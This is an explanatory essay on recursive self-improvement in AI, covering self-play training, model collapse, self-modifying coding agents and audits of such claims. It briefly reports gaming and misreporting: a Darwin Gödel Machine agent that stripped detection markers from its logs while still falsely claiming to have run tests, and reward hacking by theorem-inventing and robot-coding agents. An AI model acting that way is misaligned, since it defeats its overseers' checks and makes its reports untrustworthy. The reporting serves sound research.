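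The exercises must get harder if the model is to keep learning. When its success rate falls to 1 per cent, only 15 per cent of the answers that even the stricter verifier accepts are right. To get back to 67 per cent, the verifier would have to accept fewer than one in every 200 wrong answers. Rejecting right answers matters much less, since the model can always make more attempts.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found a similar pattern. Researchers have demonstrated more self-improvement where the checker is stronger, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. Three-quarters of the surveyed papers date from 2026, so few people have had time to repeat the results.

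### Problems that a model sets itself

STaR depends on people for its questions and answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write the questions and uses the programming language Python to work out the answers. The same model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to work out the program, the input or the output from the others. For example, a program that sorts a list and drops repeats turns the input [3, 1, 3] into the output [1, 3]. The solver might have to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program after seeing a few inputs and outputs. Python checks each attempt by running the code.

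The proposer also gets a reward, which is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise one minus the solver's success rate. The proposer gets 0.875 for a task that the solver completes once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one that it completes seven times in eight, so training pushes the proposer towards tasks that the solver can only just do.

On an average of coding and maths benchmarks, a model with seven billion weights rose from 40.2 to 50.4, and one with fourteen billion rose from 40.1 to 53.3. A model with three billion gained only 5.7 points. On tasks like the ones it practised, it seemed to stop improving after about 200 training steps, while the two larger models kept improving. The "zero" refers to the practice problems, since all these models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code. Much of the seven-billion model's gain was in maths,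 where it rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had practised only on code. The puzzles about short programs probably taught it to use what it already knew rather than teaching it much new mathematics.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) went further and did without Python. It uses two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers each of them several times. The Solver's most common answer counts as the correct one. If a share *s* of its attempts agree on that answer, the Challenger's reward is the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*, which is largest when exactly half agree. The Solver can learn the most from questions that split its attempts, but its most common answer is also least reliable on those questions.

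The project page for *R-Zero* gives average scores on maths benchmarks for each round. A four-billion-weight model scored 42.6 before training, then 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after one, two and three rounds. An eight-billion-weight model went from 49.2 to 53.4, 53.8 and 54.7. The first round brought more than four-fifths of the smaller model's gain and about three-quarters of the larger one's.

### Whether the gains last

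*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that when R-Zero continues past its third round, scores typically level off or fall back towards those of the untrained model. Li and colleagues traced the decline to repetition. R-Zero penalises the Challenger for writing similar questions, but it compares only their wording, and only within one batch. The Challenger can therefore reuse questions from earlier rounds, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same equations. Li and colleagues kept a memory of all earlier questions and had a model translate each question into a short program, so that they could compare solution methods instead of wording. With these changes, the four-billion-weight model reached 52.6 on the maths benchmarks after five rounds.

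Progress often seems to stop after three or four rounds. In *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which trains a model to write spreadsheet formulas, accuracy on an unfamiliar set of tasks rose from 63.4 to 69.1 per cent over four rounds and then hovered around 69. Exact matches among the formulas the model produced for its own training rose from round to round, from 71.4 to 76.1 per cent. The paper's explanation is that the model has less to learn from its own examples as they approach the best it can do. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) ran a related method for six rounds, and scores flattened after the third. It treats such methods as a form of imitation, which can improve a model only up to a limit.

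A group's average score can rise every round even if no model improves twice, because a different model may improve each time. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) therefore followed four separate lines of models over three steps each. One line improved at every step. Another improved twice and then got worse, a third made no clear gain after its first step, and the fourth had no further round of training accepted after the first generation. The experiment's own criterion required two successes out of four, and it got one. A newer experiment in the same paper, which used a code interpreter to supply the answers, roughly doubled a four-billion-weight model's accuracy on a fresh exam.

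*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how the generate, check and retrain cycle has developed since 2022. It trains a seven-billion-weight model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In each round, a Conjecturer takes each theorem still unproved and writes an easier, related one. A Solver makes eight attempts at every theorem, old and new, and Lean checks them. The Solver then trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proves no more than half the time.

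Apart from the fixed targets, the main difference from the other systems is a third role, the Guide, which rates how relevant and how clearly stated each invented theorem is. The Conjecturer's reward is this rating multiplied by a score for difficulty. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, more than 80 per cent of the invented theorems ended up with conclusions that strung alternatives together with "or". These were hard enough to earn a reward, but they didn't help the Solver with the real targets. Bailey and colleagues think this kind of reward hacking is why earlier systems levelled off.

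With the Guide in place, the model kept proving new theorems for 200 rounds. It took fewer than 80 to pass the extrapolated limit of the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning in the study. By the end it had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights, but the comparison favors the smaller model, which had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem over the whole run, while the larger one had four. People were also more involved than the word "self-play" suggests. They supplied the target theorems, and during a long trial run they read the Conjecturer's output, identified its flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to address them.

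### Model collapse

Repetition is a mild case of a more general problem. When a model learns from another model's output, rare information tends to disappear. Suppose one document in a hundred mentions some fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 100 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none does and those documents replace the old data, the fact is lost to the next model and to every later model trained the same way. If the fact survives the first generation, it faces a similar risk in the next, and the chance that it has disappeared after ten generations is over 80 per cent.

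*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) describes model collapse as a gradual drift away from the original data when models train repeatedly on their own outputs. In the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the training set, trained the next model on that, and so on. The later models made more and more errors. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

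Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), pointing out that developers don't have to discard the old data. They repeated the experiment with language models and with models of images and molecules. Performance got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed roughly stable when they added the output to that data.

They also worked out why for a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Under replacement, each generation adds a fresh helping of error of the same size, so after *n* generations the error is *n* times what it was after one. If the data accumulate in equal portions, the *i*th portion makes up only 1/*i* of the total when it arrives, and it contributes about 1/*i*² as much error. The total is then at most

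1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation, however long the process continues. In the example of the rare fact, the original document that mentions it remains in the pile.

That seems to solve the problem for a careful developer who keeps the human text. It is less reassuring about the open web, where model-written pages mix with human ones and mostly carry no label. Adding unchecked output to old data also only stops a model from getting much worse. For the model to get better, something has to separate good outputs from bad ones.

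A similar safeguard is possible when models write their own problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies R-Zero by showing the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixing human-written problems of medium difficulty with the invented ones.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

Even with a perfect checker, a model can train only on right answers that it sometimes produces. Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that this sort of training mostly does not teach a model anything new. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems, allowing each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and then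 overtook them. Nearly every problem that a trained model could solve was one that its original could also solve occasionally.

Suppose, for example, that the original model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. Training raises its success rate on A to 90 per cent, but the model stops trying the unusual approach that occasionally worked on B, so its success rate there drops to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. Given 256 attempts at each problem, though, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92 per cent chance of solving B, which the trained model never solves.

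One reply is that this measure gives too much credit for luck. Competition maths problems often have whole-number answers, which a model making hundreds of attempts can reach by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. On recent competition problems, the trained model then stayed ahead however many attempts were allowed. But another language model judged the reasoning, so the result is open to the usual doubts about model judges.

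Liu and colleagues, in *ProRL* (2025), objected instead that the training in such comparisons had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model reliably solved some tasks that the original failed however often it tried. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some maths benchmarks, however, they too found that the range of problems the model could solve had stayed the same or shrunk. Bailey and colleagues' theorem prover is further evidence that training can extend what a model can do, since it beat both ordinary reinforcement learning and repeatedly sampling from the starting model.

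The two positions are probably closer than they look. No finite number of failures proves that a model could never solve a problem, so "new ability" always means new within some number of attempts. Greater reliability also becomes something like a new ability when tasks are long. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time completes a ten-step task in 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent a step, it completes the task in 60 per cent of attempts, which gives it successful examples to learn from that it hardly ever had before.

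### Records of work with tools

When the code-writing model fixes a bug, it searches the code, edits a file, runs the tests, reads an error message and tries again. A log of these steps can be training data for the next model. Unlike an answer the model writes on its own, the log includes information from outside the model, such as a compiler's error messages, which depend on the program and not on what the model expected. Logs also show how to recover from mistakes, which published code does not.

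A developer can filter logs much as STaR filters answers, by keeping the ones that end with the tests passing. But the logs are long, and keeping a whole log also keeps its mistakes. A log of forty steps may include a dozen mistaken steps as well as the one that solved the problem.

Models can set themselves tasks of this kind too. The agents in *Agent0* start as two copies of the same model and learn to use tools without outside data. *Tool-R0* (2026) ran five rounds of self-set tool tasks. Its smaller models peaked around the third round and then levelled off or got slightly worse, while a larger model was still improving at the end. The paper also tried self-set practice as preparation for ordinary training on human examples, and after three rounds the combination did better than either alone.

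### Robots

No archive of robot experience compares with the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's online video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, but video doesn't record force, such as how hard someone grips a jar to open it.

The most direct substitute is demonstration. A person steers a robot arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements, and a model learns to predict the next movement. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's time. Simulation produces data much faster, since a computer can run thousands of virtual kitchens at once, but virtual friction and sauce bottles never behave quite like real ones. Fleet practice avoids that problem by having many real robots attempt a task and pool their results.

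With real robots, however, a person has to put the bottle back after each attempt and decide whether the attempt worked. If an attempt takes a minute, and resetting and scoring take half a minute, one person can keep three robots busy, and 10,000 attempts take 83 hours of that person's time. A model can make 10,000 attempts at programming exercises without anyone present.

Automation can take over some of this. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes ENPIRE, a recent system that automatically resets the scene and checks the result while coding agents revise the robots' training code. ENPIRE succeeded almost every time on several tasks that need dexterity.

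Wang's own experiment went less well. Coding agents, running first on GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra, spent 123 rounds over several weeks improving the software of a simulated kitchen robot. The robot had to move mustard and mayonnaise from the counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. In each round, the robot attempted the task, an evaluator judged every step from the exact state of the simulation, and the agents studied the failures, including camera pictures. The agents could then rewrite the robot's skills or install outside models, subject to tests. People could repair the evaluators, tests and memory around the agents (the harness) but could not write any robot code. Because this was one run with no control group, the results can suggest causes but not measure them.

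The agents discovered things nobody had told them, such as that the condiments start out of the robot's sight. Once the evaluator reported this correctly, an agent asked for a model that chooses viewpoints, found a bug in it, and turned it into a working skill for looking around. But the robot never completed the fridge task. In the last twenty rounds it failed at the same points every time, although the agents kept producing changes that passed their tests.

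One obstacle was the phrase "top shelf", because the robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which was the top one. The agents couldn't change what the vision models could recognize, so they wrote geometric rules in code, until a single skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about three thousand lines. The rules worked on the recorded scenes but failed when the viewpoint changed. Wang later showed four recorded views to a freely available vision-language model, and it picked the right shelf in all of them. The agents were also vision-language models and had seen the pictures, but they could pass information to the robot only by writing code. They tried other vision-language models only after a person suggested it, and the first ones they installed never ran because no skill called them.

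The length of the task was another obstacle. The chance of completing it is the product of the chances of getting through each step, so improving one step raises overall success by

(chance of reaching the step) × (improvement) × (chance of finishing afterwards).

If the robot finds its target one time in four and then gets within reach of it half the time, it will attempt a grasp in only one run out of eight. If the remaining steps together work one time in ten, doubling the success rate of the grasp from 40 to 80 per cent raises success at the whole task from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The robot also has few grasps to learn from or to test a change on. In Wang's run, almost all the accepted changes were to perception, the first step of every task. One improvement to grasping did better in repeated comparisons in new scenes, but the robot completed no tasks in the five rounds that followed.

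The harness caused much of the trouble. For a long time the evaluator treated anything within a sphere around the arm's base as reachable, so the agents' software learned to park the robot within a millimetre of the maximum distance, too far away to grasp anything. About two dozen changes were accepted based on failures that the agents had already seen. When Wang repeated tests on which the old and new versions had produced different results, nearly half of the differences disappeared. The memory listed some requests for new models as failed attempts although nobody had tried them, and an agent that read this declined to ask again.

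People made 113 repairs to the harness over the whole run, about two for every accepted change from the agents. Agents first revealed several of the faults by declining to alter a skill and explaining why, but the experiment's rules allowed only people to fix them.

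## How a system changes its own weights and code

In Wang's kitchen experiment, the agents could rewrite the robot's skills but not the tests used to evaluate them. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in 2003, has no such restriction. Once it has proved that a rewrite will help, it can change any part of its own code, including the part that selects rewrites.

### Proof before change

The machine begins with an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms. As Schmidhuber restates it in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the axioms describe the hardware, the original software, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a goal in the form of a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect. The machine then works like this:

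1. The problem solver gets on with its task while another part of the program searches for proofs.
2. The search looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now would bring more utility than continuing to search.
3. When it finds such a pair, the machine switches. The new program may have a different problem solver, a different proof search, or no proof search at all.

A system that accepts any small gain can end up with a program that blocks a larger one. Before each rewrite, the Gödel machine must prove that switching now is better than waiting for a different rewrite, which is why *Gödel Machines* calls each rewrite globally optimal. This guarantee holds only if the machine's axioms are correct.

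Proofs that a rewrite will help are rarely available, partly for a logical reason. A rewrite might run an arbitrary calculation in the background and perform better if that calculation ever finishes. Proving that the rewrite helps would then require knowing whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no general method can determine this for every program. Many particular rewrites are still easy to prove better, such as a sorting routine that gives the same outputs in fewer steps.

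For a language model, the environment is the bigger obstacle. Suppose the code-writing model proposes doubling the share of Python in its successor's training data. Proving that this would help requires axioms about what users will ask for next year and how billions of weights respond to billions of examples, and nobody knows how to write them.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people will not find one either. That is true of rewrites that can be proved useful, but engineers often adopt changes because a trial run went well, even though they couldn't prove the changes useful, and many of those changes help.

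Practical systems make a change, test the result on some tasks, and keep the change if the score goes up. This needs no axioms, but scores are noisy. If two versions of a coding agent each solve about half of 50 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 10 percentage points. For a true difference of 4 points to be twice the standard error, each version needs to be tested on about 1,250 tasks.

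### Rewriting the scaffold

The scaffold is the easiest part to change, since it is ordinary code that the model can read. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, borrows Schmidhuber's name but replaces the proof with a benchmark and a kind of natural selection:

1. An archive starts with one coding agent, which is a language model in a simple scaffold that lets it run commands and edit files.
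2. A program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
3. A model reads the logs of tasks that the parent failed and proposes a change. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The resulting child attempts programming tasks, ten at first and up to 200 if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent.

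People set the language model, the tasks and the rules for choosing parents. A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost around 22,000 dollars. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. *Beyond Superintelligence*, an overview of the field, cites this result as a sign that people are now building the loop Good described. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and began to make several attempts at a bug and choose among them. The language model never changed, so all of the gain came from using it better.

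The developers also ran the search with parts removed. When one unchanging agent made all the modifications, progress stalled and the best score was 39 per cent. When the system kept no archive and always modified its most recent agent, it reached only 23 per cent, presumably because it could not go back after a bad change.

Later systems changed how the search chooses which agent to develop. A high-scoring agent can have poor descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses agents by estimating how well their whole line of descendants does. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a related system, also changes its judges.

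By 2026 the main difficulty was getting gains to carry over to new tasks. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) collects several examples. The Mendel Gödel Machine raised its accuracy from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on the 60 tasks it evolved on, but the finished scaffold gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. A comparison scaffold from the Huxley method lost 3.4 points on one of them.

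*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) reports that another 2026 system, RRSI, tries to prevent this by favouring mechanisms that work in many settings over tricks that suit one benchmark. When RRSI's developers switched off that preference, the search reached 92.8 on its own tasks, the highest score of any version they tried, but 40.3 on unfamiliar tasks, within a point of the starting scaffold. AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent, keeps only the changes that hold up on separate benchmarks.

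### Rewriting the weights

Neither a person nor a model can look through billions of weights and see which ones to alter. A model can, however, write the material that training then uses to alter them. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT built such a system, SEAL, and described it in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). In their main experiment it ran as follows:

1. The model reads a short passage and writes notes on what follows from it.
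2. A program trains a copy of the model on the passage and the notes.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without being able to see it.
4. After trying several sets of notes for each passage, the program keeps the notes whose copies answered best.
5. Training teaches the model to write more notes like those, and the cycle repeats.

People chose the passages, the questions, the scoring and the training method. Each round required 750 small training runs (50 passages, with five sets of notes for each and three repeats), which took about six hours on two high-end chips.

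The model had seven billion weights and answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before training on the passages, and 33.5 per cent after training on the passages alone. Adding notes that the model wrote before any SEAL training raised the score to 39.7 per cent. With notes it wrote after two rounds of SEAL, the score was 47.0 per cent, slightly higher than with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

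Further rounds added little. Also, when the model trained on one passage after another, each update damaged what it had learned from earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is one reason companies keep a deployed model's weights fixed.

SEAL trains a model to write better notes, which makes it better at learning, and that matters for recursive self-improvement. But the reward depends on having questions with known answers about each passage. A model reading a new research paper has no such questions, so it would need another way to evaluate its notes.

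### Rewriting the algorithms that train and run models

A successor also benefits if the programs that train it run faster. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, searches for better algorithms in this way:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version of it.
2. The system picks some earlier versions from a database, both high-scoring and unusual ones, and puts them in a prompt.
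3. Gemini models, one fast and one more capable, write changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs each new version, with cheap tests first so that bad ones drop out early.
5. The scored versions go into the database for later prompts.

The Gemini models' weights and the evaluator stay fixed. A search typically needs thousands of model outputs, and the developers could spend about 100 hours of computing evaluating a single candidate.

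AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also made a piece of code used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent. A 23 per cent speedup saves about 19 per cent of a program's running time, so this code must have accounted for about 5 per cent of the total training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

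AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a faster Gemini training run is a small step towards a better AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues described these gains as moderate and said the feedback takes months because it comes only with the next model.

ASI-Evolve, a 2026 system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, extends the search to training data and model design. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that the system found a change to the attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates words to one another) that raised a benchmark score by 0.97 points, while the comparable human improvement was 0.34 points. One of the system's developers, Xu Weixian, said that people always propose an experiment's purpose and core ideas. A critic interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) similarly objects to claims of recursive self-improvement in general because people still decide which part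 of the code an AI should improve.

### Training a larger model without anyone stepping in

Most of these searches rely on cheap trials. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, tried what happens when every trial is expensive. Their system at Amazon ran the post-training of a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights, for a public competition on logic puzzles. It went through four rounds over several weeks, on clusters of H200 chips:

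1. Eight identical agents each copy the same training package, which people wrote and checked beforehand. One repeats it unchanged to measure noise, and each of the others explores a different kind of change, for example to the mix of data.
2. The agents train their models, fix crashes, test the results and report.
3. Another agent summarises the reports and fetches the scores from the competition's public leaderboard.
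4. A further agent rewrites the search instructions for the next round, under rules that it cannot change.

Only the instructions carry over from one round to the next. Every round starts from the original package, so that results stay comparable.

| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting package | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
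| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score put the system eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries, one point behind the best human submission at 0.87. Nobody intervened after the start, but people had done some of the research before the loop ran, when they tried and abandoned a different design in which specialised agents handed work to each other.

In the third round, the agents raised the internal score sharply by training the model on equation puzzles, which looked like its weak point, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The next set of instructions therefore told agents to distrust internal gains and look for changes that improved the leaderboard score, even if they lowered the internal one. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery because the system had changed what it used as evidence.

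I would be more cautious about that if the rules had said nothing on the subject.

People had already written into the rules the system followed that the leaderboard score takes priority over the internal score, and that the gap between the two is a signal to watch. The system applied this guidance sensibly, which is useful, but it did not have to invent it.

The leaderboard score also guided the search, so it is not an independent test of the result. The one-point steps in the last two rounds are small, and the experiment ran only once. Shi and colleagues later ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but had no human entries for comparison.

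*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint by Duan and colleagues, proposes a five-level scale for classifying such systems. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the levels. At the first, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the second, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it decides what new information or experience it needs, and adapts after deployment. At the fifth, it persistently refines the methods by which AI improves. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and successors inherit it.

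A-Evolve-Training probably belongs around the second level. Its agents chose what to try within a procedure that people had designed, and the model they trained did not take over the agents' work. The scale measures who makes the decisions, not how large the gains are, so a system could move up the scale while improving very little.

Peter Bentley doubts that such experiments lead towards full recursive self-improvement. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* summarises his view that systems have improved through feedback for decades, in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. He is right that the feedback loop is old, but it can now make different kinds of changes. Older methods mostly adjusted settings that people had listed in advance, whereas these agents can rewrite the program that prepares the data. The leaderboard score does not measure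 whether that leads to recursive self-improvement.

### Whether improvement requires introspection

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that present models lack something more basic. They start from John von Neumann's work on machines that build machines. He thought that a machine below some critical level of complexity can only build simpler ones, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. His self-reproducing machine had two parts, a working mechanism and a tape describing it.

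The argument by analogy goes roughly like this:

1. To improve itself completely, a system must be able to modify any relevant part of itself.
2. To choose modifications well, it must predict how it would behave after them.
3. For that it needs an adequate description of itself, which it can run as a simulation. Zhang and colleagues call this introspection.
4. Present language models show only fragments of this ability.
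5. So their self-improvement is likely to remain partial, to depend on outside help, or to degrade.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that introspection in this sense is possible. Roughly, any program can be written to have access to its own full text without containing an endless series of nested copies. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct an introspective program and prove that it is, in a certain sense, equivalent to a Gödel machine.

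The mathematics shows that such programs exist, but not that useful self-improvement needs one. Zhang and colleagues call introspection only a "candidate necessary condition" within their formal setting. I think the second premise is the weak point in applying the result to practice.

A system can test a modified copy of itself instead of predicting how the change will affect it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Biological evolution produced human brains this way, without any description of a brain to work from.

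Whether an AI system can inspect and change its own weights depends on what counts as part of the system. A language model on its own cannot inspect its weights, but an agent with access to its weight file, training code and a cluster of chips can copy the file, retrain the copy and measure the results. To build a better successor, the agent needs to understand the training recipe, which human researchers do without being able to read the weights either.

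A program that can describe itself can't necessarily improve itself. For example, a program a few lines long can print its own source code, but running it doesn't make it better at any task.

Zhang and colleagues cite the fact that most self-improvement loops level off quickly as evidence for a threshold. But weak judges and repetitive data would produce the same pattern, and they accept that model collapse is a separate explanation. They also don't quantify how close a model is to the threshold. A fairer test would vary how much access the same system has to its own code and internal workings, with the budget held equal, and measure whether its gains last longer with more access.

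### Telling recursion from ordinary optimisation

A rising score shows that each new version of a system is better at the tested tasks. Recursive self-improvement also requires each version to be better at making improvements, which is harder to detect. Suppose a coding agent raises its own score from 20 to 30 per cent, and the new version then raises it from 30 to 50. The second gain is twice as large, but perhaps the agent at 30 per cent needed only one more tool to improve that much, and the original version could have added it just as easily. Gains can also shrink while a system gets better at making improvements, because the remaining tasks are harder.

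The way to separate these possibilities is to give both versions the same job:

1. Make two identical copies of one starting system.
2. Let the original improver work on one copy and the later improver on the other, with the same budget.
3. Test the two results on tasks that played no part in either search.
4. Repeat this with new random seeds and preferably from several starting systems.

If the later improver reliably produces better results, the process has improved its own ability to improve. Showing that the gains compound would require repeating the comparison over several generations and finding that the advantage grows.

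Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test and describe a few examples. In MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of a released system, and the updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy. STOP, a 2024 system that rewrites the program it uses to improve other programs, passed the test with GPT-4 as its language model but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE²'s developers compared an agent the system had discovered with the one people had engineered, running each three times as the outer agent. The results were 0.780 and 0.782, which the developers called inconclusive.

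The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with an unchanging modifier shows that letting the modifier change was worthwhile over the whole run. But the two searches soon had different agents to modify, so the comparison does not show that a late modifier would beat an early one if both started from the same agent.

Swap tests are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers up to 17 October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement, and found 90 studies that ran a loop and called it by that name. Of these, 26 claimed to have made a better improver. 23 of those reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starts with matched budgets. Three found the later improver better, and the fourth, STOP, had mixed results.

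Other checks were more common. Of the 90 studies, 54 tested the final system on tasks not used in selection, and 20 ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results. These counts are probably too high. An AI assistant did the first reading of the papers, and when a person independently read a random sample of 30, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. Among the sampled studies that called their own work recursive self-improvement, 45 per cent had tested on tasks not used in selection and 14 per cent had tested repeated runs of the loop.

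The audit covers only papers that use the phrase, and a missing test doesn't mean a system failed it. Still, the audit found very little direct evidence of recursion, and almost all of that evidence concerns a single step.

### What can pass for progress

Leakage occurs when information about the test reaches the system under test. The obvious case is a model that has seen the answers in training, but selecting among versions of a system can also cause leakage. If developers save ten versions and report the one that did best on the final benchmark, they have used that benchmark for selection as well as evaluation. Among the 90 studies, 14 used their evaluation tasks in both ways. Leakage can also occur through memory. A system called SwarmRSI carried research notes into new tasks, and those notes included components of solutions, so a good score there could reflect what it had stored and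 be weak evidence of how well it improves things.

Luck alone produces a surprising amount of false progress. Suppose a loop tests its starting system and 99 proposed changes on 50 tasks, and accepts any change that scores higher than the best so far. Suppose also that none of the changes has any effect, so every version has a 50% chance of passing each task. A result that Chen, Zhu and Zheng derive implies that, on average, the loop would accept about four changes and its final score would be about 18 percentage points above the first, even though the expected gain on new tasks is zero.

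By the same calculation, luck of this kind adds less than 9 points with 80 candidates and 200 tasks, so it cannot explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point rise. But it could explain smaller gains. When the developers of a system called Athanor retested 23 of its best candidates, 19 averaged lower in the later tests than they had scored in their first.

A direct way to measure the effect is to run the same loop with shuffled feedback, so that it selects at random, and see how much the reported score still rises. Of the 90 studies, 17 included a similar control.

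Shuffling does not expose reward hacking, because a system that exploits its test does get a higher score. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the developers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run software tests. A checking program looked for certain markers in the agents' logs to catch these claims. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers while still making false claims.

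## How AI systems do the research that produces a successor

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine start searching after a person has decided what to improve and how to score it. Research on a new model also includes thinking of an idea worth trying before the search, and deciding afterwards whether to use it in a training run that will occupy a data centre for months.

Suppose the team behind the code-writing model wants its successor to recover better from its own mistakes. The project might go like this:

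1. Someone chooses a question, such as whether it helps to train on logs that include failed attempts.
2. Someone designs an experiment. Two small models could train on the same logs, one with the failures left in and one with them cut out.
3. Someone writes the code that prepares the logs, trains the models and tests them.
4. Someone launches the runs on a cluster of chips, watches them, and restarts the ones that crash.
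5. Someone interprets the results. The model that saw failures scores 3 points higher, but it also trained on more text, which might explain the difference.
6. Someone decides whether the failures go into the successor's training data.

Agents already do some of the work at most of these steps, but their share varies a great deal from one to the next.

### Questions and experimental designs

OpenAI sorts its researchers' use of coding agents into six phases defined by the institute Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents' output grew in every category between January and August, but that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of it. Planning would look small by this measure even if agents did a lot of it, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the code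 for a project takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says directly that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Agents have made more progress on design. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The study scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong model 80, a method that brought the strong model to 75 would close three-quarters of the gap.

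Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while the AI agents recovered 97 per cent. The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing their findings with each other, for a total of 800 hours and about 18,000 dollars of compute. That is about ten times the perhaps 80 hours two people would work in a week, but the agents cost only about 22 dollars an hour.

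The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The winning method also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### Code

Anthropic reports that it could trace more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026 to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have publicly given estimates of 90 per cent or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic regards the lower figure as conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from programs that generate code automatically.

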